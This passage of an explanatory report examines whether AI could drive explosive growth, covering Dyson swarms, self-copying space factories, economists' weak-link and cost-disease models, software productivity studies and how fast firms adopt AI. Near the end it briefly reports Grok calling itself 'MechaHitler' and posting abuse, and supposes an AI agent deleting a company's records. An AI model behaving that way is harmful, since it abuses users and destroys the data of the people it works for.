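The time needed to dismantle Mercury is not such a serious objection to a Dyson swarm, because the builders may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg think the mirrors would probably be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An iron film that thin weighs about eight grams per square metre, roughly 1/500 of their 3.92 kg average. If half of the mined material were usable, film for the whole sphere would take only about 0.2% of Mercury. Removing that much with the surface at 1,000 K would take about 45 years,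 compared with 13,000 for the whole planet. The frames, engines and transmitters would require more material, perhaps much more, but nobody has designed them.

thequantummilkman also suggests mining asteroids. They have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass, so they are easier to take apart without overheating. The asteroid belt contains less than 1% as much material as Mercury, but that is still several times the mass of the film. Sunlight there is only about a fiftieth as strong as at Mercury, however, so an industry that ran on it would grow more slowly unless it sent its collectors closer to the Sun.

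### Factories that copy themselves in space

No factory can yet make all its own parts, even on Earth. According to Clark, NASA researchers worked out in 2016 how to start a self-sustaining industry on the Moon with 12 to 41 tonnes of equipment. Clark estimates that sending that equipment to the Moon on SpaceX's Starship rocket would cost $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion.

The first machines would make gases, crude metals and solar cells. Robots would then repeat roughly the industrial development of the 1700s to the 2000s, with each generation of machines making better ones. Cameras, motors and computers would at first come from Earth, and the sixth generation would be the first to make all its own electronics. The NASA researchers thought this would take a few decades, and that industry in the asteroid belt could outgrow Earth's within a few decades more. They expected to need only AI about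 as capable as a mouse, so better AI might shorten the schedule considerably.

Machines in space would have to make practically everything in a Dyson swarm. If 1% of the mass of the thinnest swarm came from Earth, that would be about 3 × 10¹⁸ kg, or more than 30 trillion Starship loads of 100 tonnes each. Even one part in a million would take more than three billion launches. Chips from Earth could help start the space industry, but it would eventually need its own chip factories.

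AI could design simpler machines that need fewer kinds of parts. The NASA researchers similarly suggested that early chips made on the Moon could have fewer transistors than those made on Earth and still be good enough for the job. The initial equipment therefore seems affordable. It's less certain how many years engineers would spend on failed prototypes first, since they would have to test mines and smelters in low gravity and a vacuum.

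### Keeping the collectors from colliding

A swarm dense enough to catch all the Sun's light would be dangerously crowded. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what would happen if its collectors stopped steering and their orbits became random. The average time before a collector hits another is roughly

(orbital period) ÷ (2π × the fraction of the star's light that the swarm covers)

For a full swarm, this is about two months at Earth's distance and about two weeks at Mercury's, where an orbit takes 88 days. Collectors would collide at tens of kilometres per second, and each collision could produce hundreds of fragments that hit other collectors. Lacki estimates that this chain reaction could destroy a full swarm at Earth's distance in a little over two days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) also concludes that a full swarm left alone on random orbits "would immediately self-destruct".

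A smaller swarm would go longer without a collision, about 16 years on average if it orbited at Earth's distance from the Sun and intercepted 1% of the Sun's light.

Builders could avoid most of this danger by planning the orbits rather than choosing them at random. They could put many collectors on the same orbit, one behind another, and keep the orbits apart. The planets disturb orbits only slowly. *Dust to Dust* estimates that a planet like Jupiter takes around 150,000 years to complete one cycle of changes to an orbit at Earth's distance. Armstrong and Sandberg regard collisions as manageable, since collectors would have ample energy for small corrections.

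Thin collectors could also steer without fuel, because sunlight pushes on them. For a perfect mirror weighing 1.53 grams per square metre, that push exactly balances the Sun's gravity (McInnes 2026, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*). For a film of eight grams per square metre, the push would be about a fifth as strong as gravity, so tilting the film could change its orbit a great deal.

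Still, the collectors' steering has to keep working. If each collector covered one square kilometre, a full swarm at Mercury's distance would have about 4 × 10¹⁶ of them. Even if only one in a million failed each year, more than 1,000 would fail every second, and repair craft would have to remove most of the failed collectors within days. The satellite constellations people manage today are far smaller.

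### Collectors that hover

Mirrors lighter than 1.53 grams per square metre could hover in place, held up by sunlight, instead of orbiting. This arrangement is called a *Dyson bubble*. Because the mirrors wouldn't cross one another's paths at high speed, collisions would be much less of a problem. A complete bubble at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh about 6 × 10¹⁹ kg, less than 3% of the asteroid belt's mass.

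McInnes studied whether such mirrors would stay in place. Far from the Sun, gravity and the pressure of sunlight both weaken with the square of the distance, so a balanced mirror that drifts stays balanced, and nothing brings it back. Close to the Sun, small deviations from this rule push a drifting mirror further from its starting point.

In a dense cloud of mirrors, any that drifted could return to position on their own. The inner mirrors shade the outer ones, so the push from sunlight weakens faster with distance than gravity does. A mirror that drifts outwards gets too little light to hold it up and falls back, while one that drifts inwards gets more light and is pushed back out. But the shaded mirrors would have to be even lighter than 1.53 grams per square metre to hover.

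This result comes from a simplified model of a uniform cloud, and McInnes finds that scattered light could make the cloud unstable again. The weight limit is also hard for a working power system to meet. Binder's lightweight solar panels weigh about 100 grams per square metre, 65 times the limit. A bare aluminium mirror could meet it, since a film 15 millionths of a millimetre thick still reflects light and weighs about 0.04 grams per square metre. A bubble would therefore probably consist of simple mirrors that direct light to heavier power stations elsewhere.

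### Cooling the swarm and moving its power

A Dyson sphere eventually has to radiate as much energy as it absorbs. If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance radiated all its heat outwards, its temperature would be about 630 K, or 360°C. Ordinary solar cells and chips don't work well at that temperature. At twice Earth's distance, where Dyson imagined his sphere, the temperature would be about 5°C, but the sphere would have 27 times the area and need far more material.

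If the computers sat further from the Sun than the collectors, the collectors would have to send them power. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a third of the sunlight hitting the collectors has to reach Mercury as useful energy after losses. A transmitter could in principle keep a microwave beam with a 12-centimetre wavelength within the width of Mercury from 100 million km away, but it would have to be about 6 km across. Nobody has built one anywhere near that size for use in space, or sent useful amounts of power over such a distance.

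The builders would also have to leave gaps to let through the light that keeps Earth habitable. They would lose very little energy this way, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

### Orbital data centres

The closest thing to this in current industry is the plan to put AI data centres in orbit around Earth, where they would run on solar power and release their heat directly into space. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, with plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, and the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip. In January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres.

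These are mostly plans and small tests. Clark reports that the AI start-up Core Automation trained a model across two groups of chips on the ground, about 9,000 miles apart, partly because satellites would have to share work over long distances. The groups exchanged updates only once every 50 training steps. The company calls training a small model across a few satellites "an ambitious first step" and considers training a trillion-parameter model in orbit much further off.

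On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Sandberg doubts that orbital data centres would be cost-effective yet, because cooling is harder in space. On Earth, air and water carry heat away from the chips, and the whole atmosphere then radiates it into space. A satellite has to carry its own radiators. Chips work best when they are cool, but a cool radiator has to be much larger than a hot one to shed the same amount of heat, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature.

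Cooling adds a good deal of weight and cost to large data centres in orbit, but it doesn't rule them out. A one-gigawatt data centre, about the size of the largest on Earth today, would need roughly 0.7 square kilometres of radiators at 60°C if both sides faced cold space. Its solar panels would cover about four times that area.

Building and running the satellites would give companies useful experience with cooling, repair and traffic control. They would learn much less about factories that copy themselves, because the satellites would come from factories on Earth. A company with one gigawatt running in orbit would have to double that about 58 times to match the Sun's full output.

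## Whether unautomated work holds back economic growth

Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double roughly every year assumes that machines do every job. Many economists accept that AI will keep improving quickly but still expect modest growth, because people will do some of the work and that will slow down everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws this conclusion from an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who also thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. The two sides disagree about how much work people will still do and how much it will limit growth.

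### Why full automation could make growth explosive

A shortage of workers normally limits how much extra machines can add to output, but with AI and robots the economy could produce workers too. Economists say that all the economy's main inputs could then *accumulate*.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, explain why growth could then accelerate. If an economy doubles its stock of machines, including the ones that do its workers' jobs, it should produce about twice as much, since it could run a second copy of every factory and office. It also has twice the resources for research. Data on how ideas get harder to find suggest that doubling research inputs eventually raises productivity by about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). Combined, these effects raise output about 2.5-fold. The economy can use that output to more than double its inputs again, so each round goes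 faster than the last.

If land or another fixed input runs short, doubling the machines might multiply output by only 2^b, with b less than 1. Growth still accelerates as long as b + 0.32 is greater than 1, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by at least 60%, before counting any new ideas.

Growth could become explosive even without new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. Using 2023 chip prices and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000. In their model, an economy that invests 20% of its output, which is normal for a rich country, would grow by 30% a year at that cost. But if matching the brain takes ten times as much computing power, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots, though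 chips keep getting cheaper.

Erdil and Besiroglu build on a 2020 review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who compared many growth models. Growth accelerates only moderately in some of these models and rises without limit in others, depending on how far machines can replace labour and speed up research. Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of this century. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate, because nobody has tested these models under similar conditions.

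### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

The best-known small estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first published in 2024. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks:

1. AI can profitably do about 5% of the economy's tasks within ten years, according to MIT Sloan's summary of his work.
2. It makes those tasks somewhat cheaper. Acemoglu's total implies an average saving of roughly 13–14%.
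3. The economy's overall productivity therefore rises by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

The resulting gain in gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, is about 1% over the decade.

*AI Economics* (2026) divides the calculation into four factors. The result is small because these are multiplied together, even though none of them is tiny. Suppose AI could help with 20% of work, using it were profitable in a quarter of those cases, wages made up 55% of the cost, and AI cut the labour needed by a quarter. The total gain would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.7%.

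Acemoglu thinks even his own figure may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. His critics think it is too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel accept his method but dispute his numbers. Using other estimates, they get a productivity gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same method but assumes that AI affects more occupations, and affects them more strongly.

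*Contra Acemoglu on AI* rejects the third step, which calculates the total gain by adding up only the savings on existing tasks. That sum leaves out faster research, which could matter much more. The essay suggests that even a fairly mild change in how researchers work could double productivity growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu's argument conflicts with the first step. If AI can eventually do nearly every task, the relevant share is close to 100%. Acemoglu's multiplication also works well only for small changes, since it holds each task's importance fixed. His estimate is a reasonable guide to the economic effect of AI that makes 5% of tasks a little cheaper. It is almost no help in predicting the effect of AI that can do virtually all cognitive work, because he assumes such AI won't arrive within his ten years.

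### Cost disease and weak links

Other economists expect slow growth even if AI becomes much more capable. Their argument starts from William Baumol's idea of *cost disease*, which is that as some things get cheaper, people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is still slow to produce.

For example, suppose a household buys one shirt and one haircut a month, at $20 each. Machines then cut the price of a shirt to $2, while haircuts take the barber as long as before and still cost $20. The household saves $18 a month, and haircuts rise from 50% of its spending to 91%. If shirts later become free, the household saves only another $2, so further progress in making shirts hardly matters.

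The same thing can happen inside a production process. A task is a *weak link* if a shortage of it limits total output, however much there is of everything else. Tasks are weak links when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to accelerate a great deal only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

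Spending on computers fits this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because the price of computing has fallen faster than firms' use of it has grown.

Jones and Tonetti use this reasoning to calculate what would happen if AI did some tasks without limit. If those tasks now make up a share s of GDP, and the elasticity of substitution is σ (sigma), output is multiplied by

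(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2% larger. They count cognitive work as half of labour's income and a third of GDP. Unlimited AI for all of that work would raise output by 50% if the elasticity were 0.5, but by less than 20% at their preferred value of 0.3.

These gains are so small partly because the formula leaves everyone else's work unchanged and excludes anything the former office workers might do next. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and doubled the labour there, output in the same model would rise by about 48% instead of less than 20%, even with no extra buildings or equipment.

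### If 95% of tasks became unlimited

To see how much this matters, imagine an economy with 100 equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers. Total output is the harmonic average of the tasks' outputs, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. This average is 100 divided by the sum of 1/x over all the tasks, where x is each task's output. If every task produces 1, total output is 100/100 = 1.

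Now AI makes 95 of the tasks unlimited. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, leaving only the five human tasks:

- If workers stay where they are, the sum is 5 and output is 100/5 = 20.
- If everyone moves to the five human tasks, each gets 20 times as many workers and produces 20. The sum is then 5/20 = 0.25, and output is 100/0.25 = 400.

The result depends heavily on how well tasks can substitute for one another:

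| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output if workers stay | Increase if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | None | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.7 | About 1,090-fold | About 21,700-fold |

Even with no substitution, moving workers from automated jobs to the remaining ones raises output 20-fold. So an economy with severe weak links can still become far richer, provided workers can make that move.

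Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies. They add that such figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by giving a task to a machine.

The example also leaves out a lot. Twenty times as many nurses would need far more hospital rooms, medicines and equipment. Many of the people who moved would need years of training, and the new workplaces would take time to build. AI wouldn't be unlimited either, since it runs on a finite number of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even if AI could do every task, output could rise no more than tenfold if AI added only nine times the present input to each one.

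Whether the change counts as explosive growth depends on how fast it happens. A 400-fold increase over 20 years means growth of about 35% a year, but over a century only about 6%. If the last five tasks always need people, the boom ends, and growth then depends on how quickly people get better at those tasks.

### Jones and Tonetti's projections

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which AI gradually takes over more tasks in both research and production. Firms do each task with people or machines, whichever costs less. Research improves the machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They describe their March 2026 draft as preliminary.

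To fit the model to history, Jones and Tonetti had to know how much work machines had already taken over. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that without further automation after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

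That calculation is sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. In the main version, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. An earlier summary of the work, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributed only around half of past growth to automation.

In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster case, income becomes infinite before 2060 if no essential task still requires people. As with the formula for self-improving software, this infinity means that growth becomes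 extremely fast and the model stops being realistic.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even the faster projection is too slow. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. (He gives the fastest projection as 13% growth by 2040, somewhat higher than in the March draft.)

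He has a point. In the faster projection, machines start by taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, halving them would take 17 years. Cotra expects AI to beat the best human experts at everything they can do from a computer by the early 2030s, which would require a much higher rate. Jones and Tonetti show that weak links slow growth a great deal if automation proceeds at a pace seen in the past. They don't test what happens if most cognitive work is automated within a few years.

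### Why GDP can mislead

We might forecast GDP correctly and still know little about what factories could build. Suppose people spend half their money on manufactured goods and half on personal care, and machines then produce 1,000 times as many goods while the amount of care stays the same. At the old prices, total output would rise about 500-fold.

But people would not keep paying the old prices for goods that had become so abundant. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and care is 0.5, the price of goods falls so far that their share of spending drops from half to about 0.1%. Statisticians in most rich countries keep updating the prices they use, so growth in goods would soon add very little to measured growth. They would report that the economy had only about doubled, because the harmonic average of 1,000 and 1 is just under 2. Over ten years, that is about 7% a year.

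The statisticians would be right, because GDP measures how much people value the extra output, and in this example they would much rather have more care. Critics also sometimes complain that GDP misses free products such as Wikipedia, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that including free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. They think measurement errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth.

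Binder's physical growth rates and a modest GDP forecast could therefore both be right, depending on which jobs still need people. If those jobs are haircuts and care, steel and electricity production could keep doubling while GDP grows slowly. If people still have to repair the mining machines, that would hold back steel production too. If factory owners or governments kept buying machinery in order to expand, its price would fall much less and GDP would rise faster.

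### Evidence from software development

Programmers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, so their work is an early test of the weak-link argument. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

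With all generations of AI tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). The gains shrank in the same way for agents that work alongside the developer. These agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the main program) by 65%, and releases by only 20%.

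Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of about 0.25. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, test it and decide what to release. The researchers also found that developers had published more new apps in four large app stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps hadn't risen. Either many of the apps were poor, or users needed more time to find them.

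Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate how the most autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents can't publish software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30%. A release may also contain more improvements than before, and AI may write more code than a task needs. The study covers public projects and app stores, so it misses most of the software that companies write for their own use.

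*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. Ten months later, the company had reached the target, with the average active developer submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2. The paper's more cautious estimate is that AI itself raised the number by 46% and other changes at the company accounted for the rest. The gain was only about 12% when developers started using AI, and it grew as they became more experienced with it.

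Reviewing all this code became a bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. In response, the company automated review too, and the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of the changes, which suggests that quality didn't collapse.

This is good evidence that a weak link can move quickly, but it doesn't show that the company produced twice as much of value, because he and his colleagues measured pull requests, not what the new code achieved. The company was also an unusually favourable case, since it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Even there, developers who adopted AI submitted 44% more pull requests in newer projects but only about 12% more in projects from before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to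 chance.

### What partial automation can show about full automation

The example with 100 tasks shows why slow growth today is weak evidence against fast growth later. Suppose AI takes over one more task each year, starting with the first, and workers immediately move to the tasks that are left. Output grows like this:

| Human tasks left at the start of the year | Growth that year |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
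| 50 | 4% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 5 | 56% |

For the first 50 years, the economy grows at an ordinary pace. After that, automation has a much larger effect even though it is no faster, because each remaining task holds back everything else. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same argument with a more general model. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of their slower projection. In the first, every task is eventually automated. In the second, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, and in the third, people always do about 3% of tasks. The results are almost identical for the next 75 years and then diverge widely.

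Modest growth doesn't prove that AI will never transform the economy, since the models that predict explosive growth also predict modest growth beforehand. Rapid progress in coding doesn't prove that explosive growth is coming either. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, growth would look the same as under full automation until the other 95% were automated, and the explosion would end before its most dramatic years.

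Software studies also measure substitution over months, which gives companies little time to reorganise, so the elasticity of 0.25 could rise as they redesign their work around AI. It could be lower in jobs where mistakes are more dangerous or the work is physical. For forecasting, it would be more useful to measure how long each new bottleneck lasts. At He and colleagues' company, AI was reviewing more code than people were within months of the target being set, but a hospital can't hand over its final checks to AI so easily.

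## How quickly people and institutions adopt AI

How long a bottleneck lasts depends partly on how quickly people change the way they work. *Diffusion*, the spread of a working technology through firms, institutions and daily life, has often taken decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's diffusion to take decades too. Their critics reply that an AI that can do a person's job could also do most of the work of integrating itself into a company.

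### Four stages from a new model to its effects

In their 2025 essay, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects into stages that run at different speeds. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, uses software as the example:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models improve | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
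| Products | Companies build AI code editors | Trials of whether users do better work | Products that work in most cases but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. Demands for safety slow the last two, especially where mistakes do serious harm. A shop can try out a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, but a hospital needs evidence before it lets AI choose a treatment.

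Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect slow change even if AI keeps improving quickly. Many readers became more sympathetic to their view in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two called this strange, because their argument doesn't depend on how good any single model is. This position is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how people use AI can test their claim.

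The newsletter uses air traffic control as its example of a very slow last stage. The system still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay causes. A better product isn't enough to change this, because no airline or airport can modernise the system by itself.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical American factory before electrification. One steam engine or water wheel turned a steel shaft that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the building. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath it. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop work in an entire room.

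Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Owners then went through three arrangements:

1. They replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. From the 1890s, they gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Workers could switch off one department while the others kept running.
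3. They put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Machines could then stand in the order in which the work was done, with cranes overhead.

The share of factory machinery that ran on electric motors grew slowly at first. The 1889 figure is a calculation from Devine's data, and the one for 1919 comes from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*:

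| Year | Share of the power capacity for driving machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% |
| 1899 | Less than 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Productivity took even longer to respond. For about three decades, output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. David (1990) remarks that an observer in 1900 could have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Between 1919 and 1929, productivity grew by more than 5% a year, and the improvement reached nearly every industry.

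Devine's figures help explain the delay. Giving each group of machines its own motor typically saved 20–25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production. The saving was less than 1% of total cost, which gave manufacturers little reason to rebuild a factory. The large gain came from the third arrangement. Manufacturers reported in 1901 that electric drive often let them produce 20–30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Some had bought motors to save coal and discovered the other benefits afterwards.

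Even owners who understood this had reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and David and Wright think adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because replacing those plants didn't pay. Putting a motor on every machine also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as using one motor per group of machines. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914–17, partly because the companies were no longer regulated by individual towns and could build regional networks.

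Reorganisation therefore accounted for only part of the delay. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) finds that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 became more productive than those who didn't, and it links the delays to power transmission and finance. Higher wages also contributed to the surge of the 1920s by giving owners another reason to reorganise. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before.

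Steam engines followed a similar course. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830. The IMF (2025) explains that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy to make a noticeable difference.

Some of these delays are much shorter for AI. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new model the day it is released, while factory owners in 1900 had to wait for a power line or build their own generators. Good AI might also work out the equivalent of the new factory layout much sooner than people did. But it can't make an old plant wear out faster, and owners may still prefer to keep a system that works.

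### Why many users can bring small gains

According to Narayanan's slides, about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The estimated resulting gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The two ranges are consistent if an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it, since 25% of 0.5% is 0.125% and 25% of 3.5% is 0.875%.

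The two figures suggest very different rates of adoption because the first counts users and the second measures the share of working hours spent using AI. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but spends hardly any working time with it. The figures also predate the wide use of AI agents, so the share of hours is probably higher now.

A firm can also save time without earning more. Its staff may finish early and not take on extra work, or competitors with the same tools may cut their prices, so customers get the benefit. The firm has to pay for software and training straight away, while larger gains may depend on changes it hasn't made yet, as they did for the owner who attached a motor to his old shafts. Profits could therefore be low whether or not AI is already useful. To find out which is the case, researchers would have to follow firms that have reorganised their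 work around AI.

Narayanan suspects that AI's unreliability explains part of the slow progress. In a keynote on 9 July 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, he reported that his team had tested models released by three leading companies over about two years. The models' accuracy rose sharply during that time, but their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points (transcript in *What will be left for us to work on?*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

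He uses "reliability" to mean whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with small changes, detects its own failures, and fails in ways people can fix. Suppose two agents both score 70% on a test. One always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can hand those tasks over and stop checking them. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone has to check all its work. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two.

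He also argued that AI has not yet replaced the workers it seemed most likely to replace. He estimated that writing and debugging code is about a third of a software engineer's work, and that the rest is deciding what to build, then testing the code, integrating it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and the rest took as long as before, each engineer could complete at most 50% more projects. His team looked into layoffs that companies had blamed on AI and found that all of those companies were under financial pressure.

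Employment has also held up in radiology and translation. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training for the job, but the number of radiologists has grown. AI translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago, according to Narayanan, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable.

These cases are good evidence that AI can match people at a profession's best-known task without eliminating the profession. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of AGI, which by definition could also do the rest of the profession's cognitive work. Total employment is also slow to reflect AI's effects, because firms may stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss experienced staff.

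Narayanan says that adaptation will take decades and has not really started, even in software. That seems slightly too strong, because the software company that doubled its pull requests in ten months also moved most of its code review to AI in that time, which is a real change in how it works. But this was a single firm changing its own procedures, which it could do without a new law or anyone else's agreement.

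### AGI as a new employee

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that history is a poor guide to how quickly AGI will be adopted. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, and computers were hard to adopt because a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. AGI could do all of this work itself. The day after a company signed a contract, the AI would start connecting itself to the company's systems and planning how to train the staff.

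Binder similarly expects the arrival of AGI to look more like skilled workers joining the economy than like the spread of cars or trains. He adds that people have already adopted generative AI faster than they did the personal computer or the internet. But the figures on working hours show that people can adopt a technology quickly without relying on it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), under the heading "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". He thinks firms make little use of AI because it can't yet pick up skills and context on the job, as employees do, or use judgement in many small tasks that change from day to day. On this view, we can infer from slow adoption today that AGI hasn't arrived, but very little about how fast firms would adopt it. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two, in the form of billions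 of humanlike minds that can copy themselves and pool everything they learn.

Narayanan's reliability results support Patel's view. If AI agents are too inconsistent to trust, the obstacle to adoption is at least partly a fault in the AI, which developers may fix.

Alexander's median estimate is that capable AI will take ten years to come into wide use, about half the time he thinks the personal computer took. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years. He gives even odds that within four years of AGI, AI will be obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. In that case, firms would still be installing the first AGI when far more capable systems arrived to help them.

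Alexander disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether the usual obstacles will still slow a much more capable AI. According to AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander's side expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and to become so capable that those obstacles no longer apply. Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity such as self-improvement could one day make his framework obsolete, but he doubts that anything a company achieves in its lab could suddenly put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles are outside the lab.

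### What AGI would still have to wait for

AGI would also face the kinds of delays that skilled workers face. An excellent surgeon who moves to a new country can't operate on her first day. She needs a licence, the hospital needs insurance, and patients have to agree to let her treat them. Her skill helps, but other people make these decisions.

**Liability.** If an AI agent deletes a company's records, someone has to pay for the damage. Narayanan says companies that rushed to automate work with agents are now discovering the costs, including legal ones. AI developers could speed up adoption by guaranteeing their systems' work, but they would do so only once failures were rare enough to insure.

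**Licences and regulation.** Some laws forbid uses of AI that would already be productive. Alexander considers regulation the strongest argument for a long delay, and it is nearly the only reason he thinks the gap might exceed ten years. But he points out that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years. Many jobs require no government approval, and he expects AI's success in those jobs to persuade regulators to allow it in others.

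**Trust.** People sometimes trust AI long before it has proved reliable. In 2025, X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project cites this as evidence that safety concerns won't hold AI back for decades. It is good evidence about chatbots, which companies can release to everyone without asking permission. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction concerns fields like medicine and aviation, where new products need approval.

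**Physical rebuilding.** AI could redraw a factory's layout in an afternoon, but builders would still need months to carry it out. New firms have an advantage because they have no old plant to write off. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six separate wings, which would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts. AGI might likewise spread through new companies that replace old ones.

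The owner of a mine or power station has to agree before AI can run it. Owners are more willing to agree when they could lose customers to a competitor, a pressure that air traffic control doesn't face.

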